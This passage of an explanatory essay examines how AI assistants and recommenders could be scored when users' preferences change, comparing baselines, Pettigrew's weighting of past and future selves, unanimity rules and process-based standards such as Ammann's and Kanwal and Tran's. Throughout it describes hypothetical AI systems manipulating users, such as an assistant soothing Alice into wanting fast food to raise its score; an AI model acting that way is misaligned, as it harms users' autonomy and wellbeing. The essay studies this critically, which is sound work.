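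More recently, Kanwal and Tran reject preventing influence as an implausible goal. They would instead have the system pursue the user's well-being within limits, including a limit on how much it may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. The assistant could then tell the traveller about the engineering works. But developers would still need a baseline for measuring the shift and have to decide how large a shift to allow.

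### What counts as doing nothing

Without the assistant, advertisers, friends and other AI systems would still influence Alice, and some of them would give less weight to her health than the assistant does. The preferences she would have had without it are therefore no purer than the ones she has now. A defender of the view can accept this, because the baseline is meant to stop a system from benefiting from changes that it causes. This requires the developer to isolate the system's own effects, but not to find preferences that nobody has influenced.

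This reply works less well when several systems push in the same direction. Suppose two assistants both steer the would-be guitarist towards the piano, and either would have succeeded alone. Removing just one would not have changed the outcome, so neither assistant influenced him by the definition, although together they changed what he wants. Comparing his preferences with those he would have had without any AI would reveal the change. But a world without AI is harder to describe than a world missing just one product, and it resembles people's own world less as they rely more on AI.

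Even for a single system, "doing nothing" can mean several things. A news feed, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues list baselines that researchers have used to measure how much recommenders amplify content, including showing the newest posts first, random posts, another company's recommender and no platform at all. A political story might reach more people than it would in a random feed but fewer than in a newest-first feed, so the same recommender could count as promoting or suppressing it. Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of ordinary news as the baseline in the clickbait case is somewhat arbitrary. They think the concept is still useful for theory, and that developers should be especially careful about influence where they can't say what inaction would be.

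The obvious baseline for a chatbot is silence, but silence may be harmful. If a user writes in despair, getting no reply could affect them more than a kind one would. Silence is only a point of comparison for measuring influence, and that doesn't make it a good way to treat people.

### Worse baselines, teaching and therapy

People's preferences sometimes change for the worse without AI. Suppose that if the system did nothing, Bob's friends would turn him into a conspiracy theorist by the second step. Natural shifts reward would then score every later step by the preferences he would have had as a conspiracy theorist. Showing him conspiracy theories would earn +100 each time, even if the system's help had kept him from becoming one.

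A defender could answer that the rule is meant to keep the developer from deciding which changes in users' preferences are improvements, not to improve users. A company that trained its assistant to correct bad opinions would have to decide which opinions are bad, and that is a serious concern when its product talks to hundreds of millions of people. But this is a stronger reason for restraint in politics than in medicine or education, where people often agree about what counts as getting better.

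Tutors and therapists are supposed to change people, and Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. The two rules treat this kind of influence differently. Someone who wants to lose a fear of flying would still want to lose it if the chatbot did nothing. Natural shifts reward can therefore favour the treatment, because the untreated person would approve of it. Constrained real-time reward forbids it, because it changes the patient's state of mind.

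Ashton and Franklin make a related objection, that both of the 2022 methods ignore meta-preferences, people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender penalised for changing tastes could keep this person in a dislike they would rather not have. The objection is strong against Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' system, which counts whatever explains a user's immediate choices as a preference and leaves out any wish to have different tastes. Natural shifts reward could accommodate the mushroom case if the score included that wish.

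The view has more trouble with good changes that nobody asked for. A pupil who has no wish to enjoy algebra may come to love it because of a good tutor. Judged by the pupil's uninfluenced preferences, the tutor's efforts to encourage that love are at best a waste of time. Defenders have to accept losing such changes or add a separate standard for them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns against treating every significant change in preferences as manipulation, and notes that deciding whether a particular change was harmful involves a debate about values.

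### Estimating preferences that nobody held

Nobody can observe what Alice would have wanted in June without her assistant, because she had one. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the same difficulty in ordinary training data. It models the responses shown to a rater as the treatment in a clinical trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. Each rater would have made some choice for any pair of responses, but researchers observe only the choice for the pair they showed.

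The usual solution is a randomised comparison. A company could give an assistant to some people chosen at random, withhold it from others, and ask both groups months later what they want. Kanwal and Tran cite a similar experiment in which people stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US election. The comparison group can supply the probabilities in natural shifts reward. If 70% of people like Alice still want to eat well without the assistant, then 70% is a reasonable estimate of the probability that she would too. The company could also ask people in the comparison group to judge what the assistant did for similar users, which would come close to the score the formula requires.

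Such estimates need large groups when the decision is close. Cancelling Alice's takeaway account is worthwhile only if 10p − 20(1 − p) is positive, where p is the chance of A, so p must be above two thirds. If 70 people in a comparison group of 100 held A, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, so p could still be below two thirds. Narrowing the margin to about three points, the gap between 70% and two thirds, would take about 730 people reasonably like Alice.

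A comparison group also lets a company measure only the assistant's average effect, not how it changed each person. If an assistant turned 100 people from A to B and another 100 from B to A, both groups would still contain the same share of each, and the company would detect no influence. Constrained real-time reward has the same limitation because it compares probabilities. People in the comparison group may also have friends and colleagues who use the assistant, so it may influence them indirectly. This problem grows as more people use the product, so a company that wants a clean comparison would do best to start before most people have it.

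Path-specific objectives require the developer to know how events would have unfolded if the system had acted but the person's preferences had developed as though it had not. No comparison group can show this, because nobody lives through that combination. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so developers would need a simulation or further assumptions about causes. The result of a simulation would depend on how closely the simulated people resembled real ones.

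### Idealised preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' ideal baseline is a user who knows all the available content and chooses freely. Such a user is better placed to form preferences than an ordinary person without a recommender. Philosophers have long used imagined people of this kind as a standard. In Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952), whether an action is right depends on how an impartial person who knew and could imagine everything would react to it. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), identifies a person's good with what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), an AI system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be.

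Idealised preferences have an advantage over the do-nothing baseline because they need not include the mistakes people would have made without AI. A better-informed Alice would reject a false belief about fast food, whether it came from her assistant or from a friend.

But the developer must first decide what counts as ideal. Calmness and impartiality are less obviously improvements than knowledge is. A calm Alice might worry too little about her health, and an impartial parent might care no more for their own child than for a stranger's. Knowledge doesn't always settle what is ideal either, as the case of the man deciding whether to adopt showed. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat idealised preferences as one case of "privileged reward", a rule that scores everything by one set of preferences that somebody has chosen as correct. They add that such a rule can still reward a system for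 pushing the actual person away from those preferences, as happens to Derek.

No one can ask the ideal person what they want, so the system has to infer it from the actual person, and the result may depend on when it starts. In January, Alice wished to be someone who never ate fast food, but by June she may wish to be someone who doesn't worry about it. Making her "more the person she wished to be" could lead to a different Alice depending on the starting month, even if she knew the same facts in both.

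## The view that earlier and later preferences should be weighed together

Each of the views so far lets one set of preferences overrule the rest, so some version of Alice can always object that her wishes were ignored. A family whose members have different tastes would normally look for a holiday that suits everyone reasonably well. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) argues that a person whose values change should choose in much the same way.

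*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) describes a person as a group of past, present and future selves who may want different things. On this view, the present self chooses for the whole group until the next self takes over.

### How the weighing works

Pettigrew measures how strongly a self wants an outcome by a number, its utility. To score an outcome, the person takes a weighted average of those numbers:

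U(outcome) = Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(outcome), summed over the selves who exist in that outcome

The weights w add up to 1. If the outcome of a choice is uncertain, the person multiplies each possible outcome's score by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose a woman who loves cooking is deciding whether her assistant should sign her up for delivered meals. She expects to lose interest in cooking whatever she decides.

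| | Cooking | Delivered meals |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 10 | 2 |
| Later self | 4 | 9 |

If the later self has weight w and the earlier self has weight 1 − w, cooking scores 10(1 − w) + 4w, or 10 − 6w, and delivered meals score 2(1 − w) + 9w, or 2 + 7w. Cooking scores higher as long as w is below 8/13, or about 0.62. With equal weights, cooking scores 7 and delivered meals score 5.5.

In Pettigrew's main example, the choice itself changes the person. Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more, and would then value the police job at 10 and the conservation job at 1. If she chose conservation, her values would stay the same. Conservation therefore scores 5. If w is the weight given to her values as a future police officer, the police job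 scores 3(1 − w) + 10w, which is higher than 5 when w is above 2/7. The value of 1 that she would give conservation as a police officer isn't counted, because that future self exists only if she joins the police.

Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise should be no further from anyone's values than necessary. For example, scoring cooking at 4 and delivered meals at 2 would be a poor compromise between the woman's two selves, because scores of 7.5 and 5 are closer to both. He proves that, on a standard measure of distance, any compromise other than a weighted average has this fault.

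### Why Pettigrew rejects the alternatives

If Aneri decided by her present values alone, she could never give them up unless doing so served them. Real-time reward instead scores each moment by what she wants at that moment. She would then have to join the police, however much the work changed her, because the job would suit her better afterwards. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to what she cares about now.

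Scoring moment by moment also gives the wrong answer for Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel. She wouldn't enjoy the writing, and she would stop caring about the achievement once the book was finished. She would never have what she wanted while she wanted it, so under this rule she shouldn't start. Pettigrew thinks she can reasonably work towards something she values. His own rule allows this because each self scores the whole course of events, including the parts that other selves live through.

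Another option is to follow people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about what to prefer. A man who prefers life without children may wish he wanted them. This wish doesn't necessarily settle the question in favour of adopting, because it may change along with his preference if he adopts. Pettigrew also sees no general reason for the man to change his preference to fit the wish rather than give up the wish.

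Finally, a change of values might be a change of opinion about what is objectively valuable. Pettigrew accepts some facts about objective value, such as that the end of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But settling Aneri's choice would require a fact about exactly how much better self-direction is than conformity, and he finds it implausible that there is one.

This is also why Pettigrew averages utilities but not beliefs. People who disagree about whether it will rain are all trying to get the same thing right, so someone choosing for a group can listen to everyone before using their own best estimate. But if the group disagrees about what matters and the chooser uses only their own values, the others can complain that this is unfair. He thinks a person's other selves would have the same complaint.

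### Setting the weights

In his paper on nudges, Pettigrew says that the present self normally owes some weight to every other self, except one whose values it finds morally abhorrent. It may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for its benefit, or to a future self whom the decision will affect especially strongly. It may also favour itself and the selves it identifies with most, much as people favour their families. Pettigrew does not offer a formula for the weights.

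Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* argues that this leaves people with little practical guidance. She discusses Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but expects that in retirement he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew can recommend the commitment because Fernando is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits. But Pettigrew's theory also allows her to give extra weight to the morally better values, in which case she should choose charity. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

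An assistant could ask its user how to weigh her earlier and later preferences, or infer the weights from her past choices, such as how much she saves for retirement. But Pettigrew points out that many people have never decided how much their future selves should count. A developer who supplied a default would then be making that decision for them.

The reason a preference changed may also matter. After their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues suggested that an AI system should follow the later answers of people who were still working out their views. An assistant with information beyond the user's choices could likewise give more weight to later preferences that the user had thought through.

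### Whether two selves' preferences share a scale

In the cooking example, a 9 from the later self is assumed to mean as much as a 9 from the present self. Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with objecting in 2015 that nothing guarantees this.

Economists can measure one person's utilities by offering gambles. They might set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 100. If the person is indifferent between cooking and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, cooking scores 70. But a scale from 0 to 200 would describe the same person equally well.

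The woman's later self could therefore just as well value cooking at 8 and delivered meals at 18, since she would make the same choices as before. But cooking now scores 10 − 2w and delivered meals score 2 + 16w, so cooking wins only if w is below 4/9, or about 0.44. With equal weights, cooking now loses by 9 to 10.

If the choice determines which later self exists, even adding a constant to that self's numbers can change which option scores higher. Suppose the woman would lose interest in cooking only if she signed up for the deliveries. Cooking then scores 10, while delivered meals score 2 + 7w, which is at most 9. Adding 5 to both of the later self's numbers leaves her ranking and the gap between the options unchanged, but delivered meals now score 2 + 12w, which is more than 10 if w is above two thirds. Pettigrew therefore needs to fix both the size of the units and the position of zero.

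Pettigrew can't avoid the problem by using rankings alone. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet three modest conditions: it must respect unanimous preferences, avoid making anyone a dictator, and rank any two options only by how people rank those two. Pettigrew also objects that rankings leave out how strongly people want things.

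One suggestion for comparing the preferences of earlier and later selves is to score everyone's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1. But then someone who imagined a new and more horrible form of torture would raise the scores of other outcomes, such as eating lemon ice cream. Another suggestion is to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves. Pettigrew replies that when values change, the value of nearly every full outcome changes with them. Aneri may like chocolate ice cream as much as ever, but every complete life in which she eats it also includes a job that she now sees differently.

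His own solution is to compare changes in value over time with gaps between values at one time. Suppose the woman's present self also values eating out at 4 and dinner with friends at 9. Her later self might judge that cooking has fallen in value by as much as the earlier gap between cooking and eating out, which was 6, so cooking is now worth 4 to her. She might also judge that delivered meals have risen by as much as the earlier gap between them and dinner with friends, which was 7, so they are now worth 9. These two judgements fix her later scale, so nobody can double all her later numbers or add the same amount to each.

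This is a good answer if people can make such comparisons. They probably can for modest changes, like losing interest in cooking, but the answer is less convincing for transformative experiences. Pettigrew himself doubts that someone without children can imagine a parent's point of view well enough to compare the two selves' situations directly. Comparing the sizes of changes seems to require some of the same insight, and the person has to do it before the later self exists. A parent looking back may also misremember how much their old life meant to them. An assistant that talked to its user every day could affect the user's memories of their earlier life as well as their preferences.

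### Nudges and autonomy

Pettigrew uses the weighted scores to repair the "as judged by themselves" test, which a nudge could pass by causing people to approve of it. In his version, a nudge is acceptable only if the weighted scores favour it both before and after it takes effect.

He illustrates this with two men deciding whether to adopt, each of whom gives his present self three quarters of the weight. Both would keep their present values if they didn't adopt.

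| | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of life without children | 12 | 120 |
| Present value of parenthood | 8 | 128 |
| Value of parenthood after adopting | 128 | 12 |
| Weighted score for parenthood | 38 | 99 |

The second man prefers parenthood now and, if he adopted, would still prefer it to his old life. But he would value his life as a parent at only 12. The nudge is therefore acceptable if judged only by which life he prefers before and after, but unacceptable if judged by the weighted scores, because 99 is less than 120.

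The first man's result is harder to accept. He doesn't want children, yet the test allows the government to nudge him into adopting if his future self as a parent gets any weight above one thirtieth, so his present objection counts for very little. This is almost the same nudge that Pettigrew used to discredit the original test. Pettigrew could reply that the man would be acting reasonably if he gave his future self that much weight and chose to adopt, but it doesn't follow that somebody else may nudge him into it.

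Pettigrew partly recognises this for people who haven't yet set their weights. He argues that a government should not shape its citizens' ends, and may nudge such people only if it has strong evidence that, both before and after the nudge, they would choose weights that favour it. He suggests that the objection may apply to any actor with great power over people's lives. A company whose assistant advises millions of people could be such an actor.

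The group view also raises problems for personal autonomy. Pettigrew (2021) sets them out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* but doesn't claim to solve them. Many philosophers say that people are autonomous if, on reflection, they endorse their own preferences. It is hard to say when they must do so, because if endorsement at the time is enough, some addicts count as autonomous, and if people must endorse their preferences in advance, many new parents don't.

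It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the whole person. If it belongs to each self, an assistant that refuses to order Alice's burger reduces the later Alice's autonomy by removing an option she wants. If it belongs to the whole person, the refusal may be one way she runs her own life. The assistant can use the weighted average to find which outcome scores higher, but not to decide whether it may impose that outcome on her.

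### Bykvist's account of prudence

Krister Bykvist offers a different way to choose between lives that would change a person's preferences. In the case that Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, discusses, someone expects to prefer being single if they marry and to prefer being married if they stay single. They can't avoid regret by choosing the option they will prefer afterwards. Some invented numbers show how his account works:

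| | Value of being married | Value of being single |
|---|---|---|
| If the person marries | 6 | 8 |
| If the person stays single | 2 | −3 |

Bykvist holds that a life should be judged by how people feel about it while they are leading it, not by how they would have felt if they had never led it. The comparison is then between the 6 the person would give to being married if married and the −3 they would give to being single if single, so they should marry. They will like their life, though they will envy single people.

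Unlike Pettigrew, Bykvist therefore doesn't let the person's opinion of a life they haven't yet led count against that life. This works well when the earlier self is simply ignorant or prejudiced. But if the first man in Pettigrew's example asked Bykvist for advice, Bykvist would give no weight to the man's present reluctance to become a parent.

In a later paper, *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns that the underlying theory of well-being may be incoherent. It is natural to say that a life is good for people if they want it, and that one life is better for them than another if they prefer it. In the table, marriage is good for the person who marries, and single life is bad for the person who stays single. Yet the married person prefers single life, so the bad life would be better than the good one. Bykvist's rule for prudence avoids this by ignoring what the married person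 thinks of single life. That seems reasonable for choosing between lives, but it gives up the idea that people's preferences always determine what is better for them.

### When the assistant decides which later self will exist

Pettigrew and Bykvist both write mainly about people choosing for themselves. An assistant trained on either rule could raise its score by making its user easy to please.

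Suppose Alice now values eating well at 10 and living on fast food at 2, and would keep those values if left alone. Her assistant could soothe her until she valued the fast-food life at x. By Pettigrew's rule, that life would score 2(1 − w) + xw, where w is the later Alice's weight. This beats the score of 10 for eating well if x is greater than 2 + 8/w. With equal weights, x has to be above 18. If the later Alice has only a tenth of the weight, x has to be above 82. Giving weight to the present Alice makes it harder for the assistant to raise the score by changing her, but doesn't rule it out. Bykvist's rule protects her even less, because x only has to be above 10.

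A defender could say that these numbers measure how strongly people want things, and that soothing is unlikely to produce a desire worth 82. That may be true, but other methods could create very strong desires. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines someone with a free lifetime supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but causes an intense desire for another dose every morning. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the addict's life goes better. Parfit thought that most people would reject such a life, and considered theories based on which whole life a person would prefer.

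Under Pettigrew's rule, each self already scores the whole course of events, so an addict who regretted the addiction could give that course a low score. This doesn't help when the new self is happy with everything that happened, as the soothed Alice is. Kanwal and Tran make the general point that aiming to satisfy expressed preferences can't distinguish respecting people's agency from shaping what they come to want.

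One way to fix the averaging of earlier and later preferences is to give no weight to preferences that the assistant produced. But applied to a good tutor, the same rule would ignore the gratitude of a pupil who came to love algebra through the tutor's teaching. A developer could instead discount only preferences produced by unacceptable means, but would then need a standard for acceptable influence, which averaging doesn't supply.

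If each major change of values creates a new self, an assistant might also affect how many selves a person has. Pettigrew notes that making the weights add up to 1 then becomes questionable, for the same reason as average utilitarianism, the view that the best population is the one with the highest average well-being. An extra self who is quite satisfied can lower the average by being less satisfied than the others. If the assistant adds up the selves' scores instead, it can raise the total by creating additional satisfied selves.

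### Requiring every set of preferences to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that stops one self's enthusiasm from outweighing another's objection. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π when the person in condition θ scores every step. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no change could make better by one set of preferences without making it worse by another. Carroll and colleagues call the full rule ParetoUD because economists call such a choice Pareto efficient.

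The rule needs no weights and no common scale, because it compares each self's score for a policy only with the same self's score for doing nothing. Doubling the later self's scores in the cooking example would change nothing. The assistant also can't justify soothing Alice by how happy she will be later, because her present self can veto it.

The problem is that every other reachable self also has a veto. By the original Bob's standard, showing him even one conspiracy theory is 110 points worse than doing nothing, and no gain to the converted Bob can make up for it. Doing nothing is therefore the only policy that passes. The same result holds for Diana and her personal trainer, so the rule also forbids the nudges she would later be glad of.

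When two selves disagree, the rule tends to preserve whatever would happen anyway. If the woman who loves cooking would keep cooking without the assistant's help, the rule blocks the deliveries, because they would leave her 8 points worse off by her present preferences. If the deliveries had already started and would continue by default, the rule would block cancelling them, because that would leave her 5 points worse off by her later preferences. The recommendation depends on what counts as doing nothing, even though her preferences are the same in both cases.

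The veto also extends to preferences the person will never have, because the rule covers every set of preferences they could reach under some policy, including policies that no one would choose. Suppose an assistant could turn its user against all medicine through a long campaign of misinformation. That possible version of the user would object to reminders to take heart pills, so the rule would forbid the reminders even if the assistant never intended to run the campaign. A system that can change people in more ways therefore has to satisfy more possible versions of them.

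Some help would still pass, such as telling the traveller who wants to arrive by ten that the train line is closed, since every version of that traveller would presumably rather know. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule will often be too conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice is sensible for a product meant to change people's politics, but too strict for a tutor or a therapist, because at least one possible version of almost any pupil or patient would rather be left alone.

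A developer could relax the unanimity rule by allowing small losses to one self in exchange for large gains to another. But deciding which losses are small enough would require a common scale and a judgement about how much each self should count, neither of which the unanimity rule needs.

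## The view that what matters is how preferences change

Even if no version of Alice has final authority over the others, her assistant can still treat her well or badly as her preferences change. Developers could therefore hold the assistant to standards for how it affects her, rather than look for the right set of preferences to serve, and accept whatever preferences result from an acceptable process. People may be able to judge that process without agreeing on which preferences she should end up with, just as they can often tell that an election was rigged without agreeing on who should have won.

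Such standards could give a reason to protect Bob from conspiracy theories but nudge Diana off the couch, which the payoffs alone could not. For instance, Diana might be able to see what her trainer is doing and switch it off, while Bob's new beliefs might make him distrust anyone who questioned them. The standards could also be grounds for approving of the tutor whose pupil comes to love algebra, and for condemning the soothing of Alice without first deciding whether she should eat burgers.

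### Legitimate and illegitimate change

*The Value Change Problem* (2023), a sequence of essays by Nora Ammann, argues for this view from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can increasingly affect how those values change. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Her argument is about values, but it applies equally to fundamental preferences.

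Ammann (2023) describes several kinds of change in *1. Premise one*. A meat-eater may replace one value with another and become a vegetarian. Someone who values courage may come to value compassion as well. Someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things may refine this to include not misleading people with true statements. She counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone another way. For example, a child who hates violence might become a pacifist or come to think that only a strong state can keep the peace.

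Her main argument for malleability is that people have limited minds and keep encountering things they have never considered. They can't already hold values about all of them, so they must form some as they go. Even if Stigler and Becker are right that basic tastes never change, the rest of her case still holds. If a person's idea of honesty can develop in several directions, an assistant can influence which one it takes, whether or not the result counts as a new value.

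To show that legitimacy depends on the process, she describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel sleeps through part of a concert, suspects that he is missing something his friend can hear, and spends weeks listening until he hears it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no view on jazz, but a recommender system keeps showing them videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed.

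Most people would object to what happened to Elsa but not to what Daniel did, although both ended up with the same taste. *The Value Change Problem* attributes the difference to self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. The cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave, even if she freely chose to attend her first meetings. Finley's case is mixed because nobody forced them to watch, but the company chose the videos largely for commercial reasons, and its feed may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

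Other writers call a similar standard authenticity. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, treat the capacity to form genuine values within one's own field as part of autonomy, alongside skilled judgement. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* adds that people may not notice when talking to an AI system changes their values, and that this can alienate them from their identity. Such changes also look suspect by the standard of self-determination, since people can't redirect a change they haven't noticed. But people also pick up tastes from colleagues without noticing, so a standard that condemned every unnoticed change would condemn many ordinary ones.

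An assistant can also wrong people by preventing legitimate changes in their preferences, even without pulling them towards their old ones. It can do this through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. People notice what they already care about. When they turn a value into a measure, such as a school's average grade, they notice even less of what the measure leaves out, such as curiosity, so they have fewer chances to discover that the measure is incomplete.

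AI systems could make this worse by pursuing the stated measure more thoroughly. A person reading job applications may notice an unexpected quality and realise the firm should have been looking for it, while a system that scores applications on the firm's existing criteria will pass over it. Likewise, an assistant that suggests hobbies only from its user's recorded interests makes the user less likely to discover one they had no reason to try. In the DeepMind model of users and their assistants, this would reduce w, the rate at which people learn from experience. Halving w from 0.05 to 0.025 would double a user's lag behind conditions from 0.04 to 0.08, even if the assistant exerted no pull.

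Even missing out on a hobby can be a wrong, according to one argument, because it is like living in a society that arbitrarily stops people from exploring new ways of life. The argument also draws on John Stuart Mill's point that people have often been mistaken about what is valuable, and so should protect their ability to change their minds. The comparison is most convincing if an assistant controls most of what its user sees, and much weaker if the user can easily look elsewhere.

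### Users who bind their later selves

Directing a change and being able to stop it usually go together, but people sometimes direct a change by giving up the ability to stop it. Suppose a gambler wants to lose interest in betting. He asks his assistant to block betting sites for a year, tell him every evening how much he would have lost, and ignore any request to stop. After two months, he asks it to unblock the sites and end the evening reports.

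If the assistant continues, it is changing a man who can no longer redirect the change, which was part of the objection to Elsa's cult. If it stops, he can't make plans for himself that outlast a change of mood. Unlike Elsa, he knew what the process would do and nobody deceived him, which seems enough to make the first two months legitimate. The legitimacy of the third month depends on whether self-determination belongs to each self or to the whole person. The same question about autonomy remained open under the group view of the self. A standard for how preferences change therefore doesn't avoid every dispute about which self has authority.

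One compromise would be a waiting period, with the assistant stopping only after the gambler had repeated his request for two weeks. He could then get past an evening's craving and still act on a considered change of mind. But somebody has to choose the length of the wait, and a craving could last longer than two weeks. Alice's instruction is a milder case, because it restricts what the assistant does for her rather than what she comes to want. She can still buy a burger herself and find out whether she has been too strict.

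### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran try to turn such standards into limits that engineers could check, at least in principle. They start from the claim that people have several layers of preference at once: short-term wants, goals they pursue as means to something else, commitments that are part of their identity, and abstract values. Alice's craving for a burger, her plan to lose weight, her picture of herself as disciplined and her concern for health may not all lead her to choose the same dinner.

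Their model extends the changing-reward model, with five variables at each step t:

- xₜ is the state of the world.
- θₜ is the person's preferences, in all their layers.
- bₜ is the person's beliefs about the world.
- aₜ is the system's action.
- mₜ is the design of the interaction, such as how the system frames options and asks questions.

The next step follows from these with some probability:

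(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Unlike the changing-reward model, this one has a separate variable for beliefs. It also separates what the system learned to do from what its designers chose. For example, recommending fast food would be a learned action, while a large button for repeating the last order would be part of the design. The system tries to maximise its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole course of events, using only policies that meet five constraints.

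Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers:

Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how far the layers disagree in situation sₜ, γ gives later conflict less weight, and ε_coh is the most conflict the system may allow. Developers would have to measure how each layer ranks the options. If Alice's cravings rank burger, pasta, salad and her values rank salad, pasta, burger, the two layers disagree about all three pairs of foods. If her cravings changed to pasta, salad, burger, they would disagree only about pasta and salad. But an assistant can reduce the conflict by changing either layer, so soothing Alice until she stops caring about her health would work as well as helping her to enjoy pasta.

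Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back with their final preferences, not wish too strongly that things had gone differently. Developers would have to ask or predict which available alternative the person would have preferred, and by how much. Using later approval as a constraint is safer than using it as a score, because the system then gains nothing by producing more approval than it needs. But the converted Bob would still pass this test, as he does under final reward.

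Bounded influence limits how far the system moves people from where they would have been under a baseline policy. If Δₜ is the distance at step t between their average preferences under the two policies, the constraint is

Σ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ_max at every step

Developers would need a comparison group or a simulation, as they would to estimate uninfluenced preferences, and a way to measure how far apart two preferences are. The baseline can be something other than inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, so a system could pass if its pupils came to like algebra about as much as a good teacher's pupils do.

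Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit how fast preferences shift, but Δₜ is the whole gap at step t, so δ_max limits the size of the gap however slowly it arose. B, the limit on the total, creates a different problem, because a lasting change counts again at every step. If B were 1 and a system permanently raised a pupil's liking for algebra by 0.1 above the baseline, the total would exceed B at the eleventh step, even if the pupil's liking never changed again. Limiting how much Δₜ can grow from one step to the next would fit the stated aim better.

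Epistemic integrity requires that the expected error not increase in any belief that shapes the person's preferences. Developers would have to identify those beliefs and score them against good evidence. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that her diet will raise her blood pressure, and it does. Her Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If the assistant had reassured her into lowering her estimate to 20%, her score would have been 0.64. The constraint covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that correcting students' mistaken folk theories changed their preferences about education.

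Empowerment under uncertainty is the constraint that a system should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want, or when their preferences conflict or keep changing. To apply it, developers would have to measure both the system's uncertainty and the person's control over what happens next. One measure of control is the mutual information between actions and outcomes. Someone with four actions that reliably lead to four different outcomes has up to two bits of control, while someone whose four actions all lead to the same outcome has none. The gambler asked his assistant to reduce his options because his preferences conflict, so the constraint would count against helping him.

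Now suppose the assistant soothes Alice without misleading her. She still knows the risks of fast food, can still order a salad, feels less torn than before and endorses the result. Four of the constraints would allow this, and only bounded influence might rule it out. But bounded influence concerns how much she changed, not how. If Daniel and Elsa moved equally far from their baselines, it would not distinguish between them, although the difference between them was the original reason for judging the process.

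### Norms for the role of an assistant

Accountants follow professional standards, including some for handling conflicting instructions from a client, and can do their job properly without a theory of the client's well-being. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should likewise follow norms suited to their social roles, and that a general-purpose assistant should aim at the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that much existing training already works like this, because the people who compare chatbots' answers judge them by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness rather than by their own preferences.

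An assistant of this kind would still learn its user's preferences, but would treat them as information rather than as its target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant admits that it is uncertain what the user wants, and recognises that the user's values can take priority over a passing request. It lets those values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. When neither option is clearly better, it helps the user understand both without taking sides. With the man deciding whether to adopt, it could help him learn about both lives and leave him to weigh his present preferences against his future ones.

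Alice's assistant can't stay neutral in this way, because it must either order the burger or not. A good assistant might remind her of her instruction, ask whether she has changed her mind, and place the order if she says yes. But a human secretary would order the burger, a personal trainer would object, and a general-purpose assistant does some of the work of both. The norm against manipulation doesn't settle the matter either, because applying it requires a way to tell legitimate changes in preference from illegitimate ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to do this.

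They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. Alice would have a say in how assistants handle changes of mind, but she could not write the rules alone. If people settled the rules before any dispute arose, neither the January Alice nor the June Alice could tailor them to favour herself. Where people have not agreed, developers could use norms that those people would hypothetically agree on. This runs into the same difficulty as idealised preferences, because somebody has to decide how reasonable and well informed the imagined negotiators are.

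*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that a new value may improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission in it, or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should come first. Respect for another person, for example, can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Alice might say that her strict diet left out how much she values meals with friends. If the assistant had only soothed her, she might have no such explanation. But an assistant that can soothe her can probably also give her a plausible reason, and the paper lists how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question.

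### Aspiration and reasoning with the user

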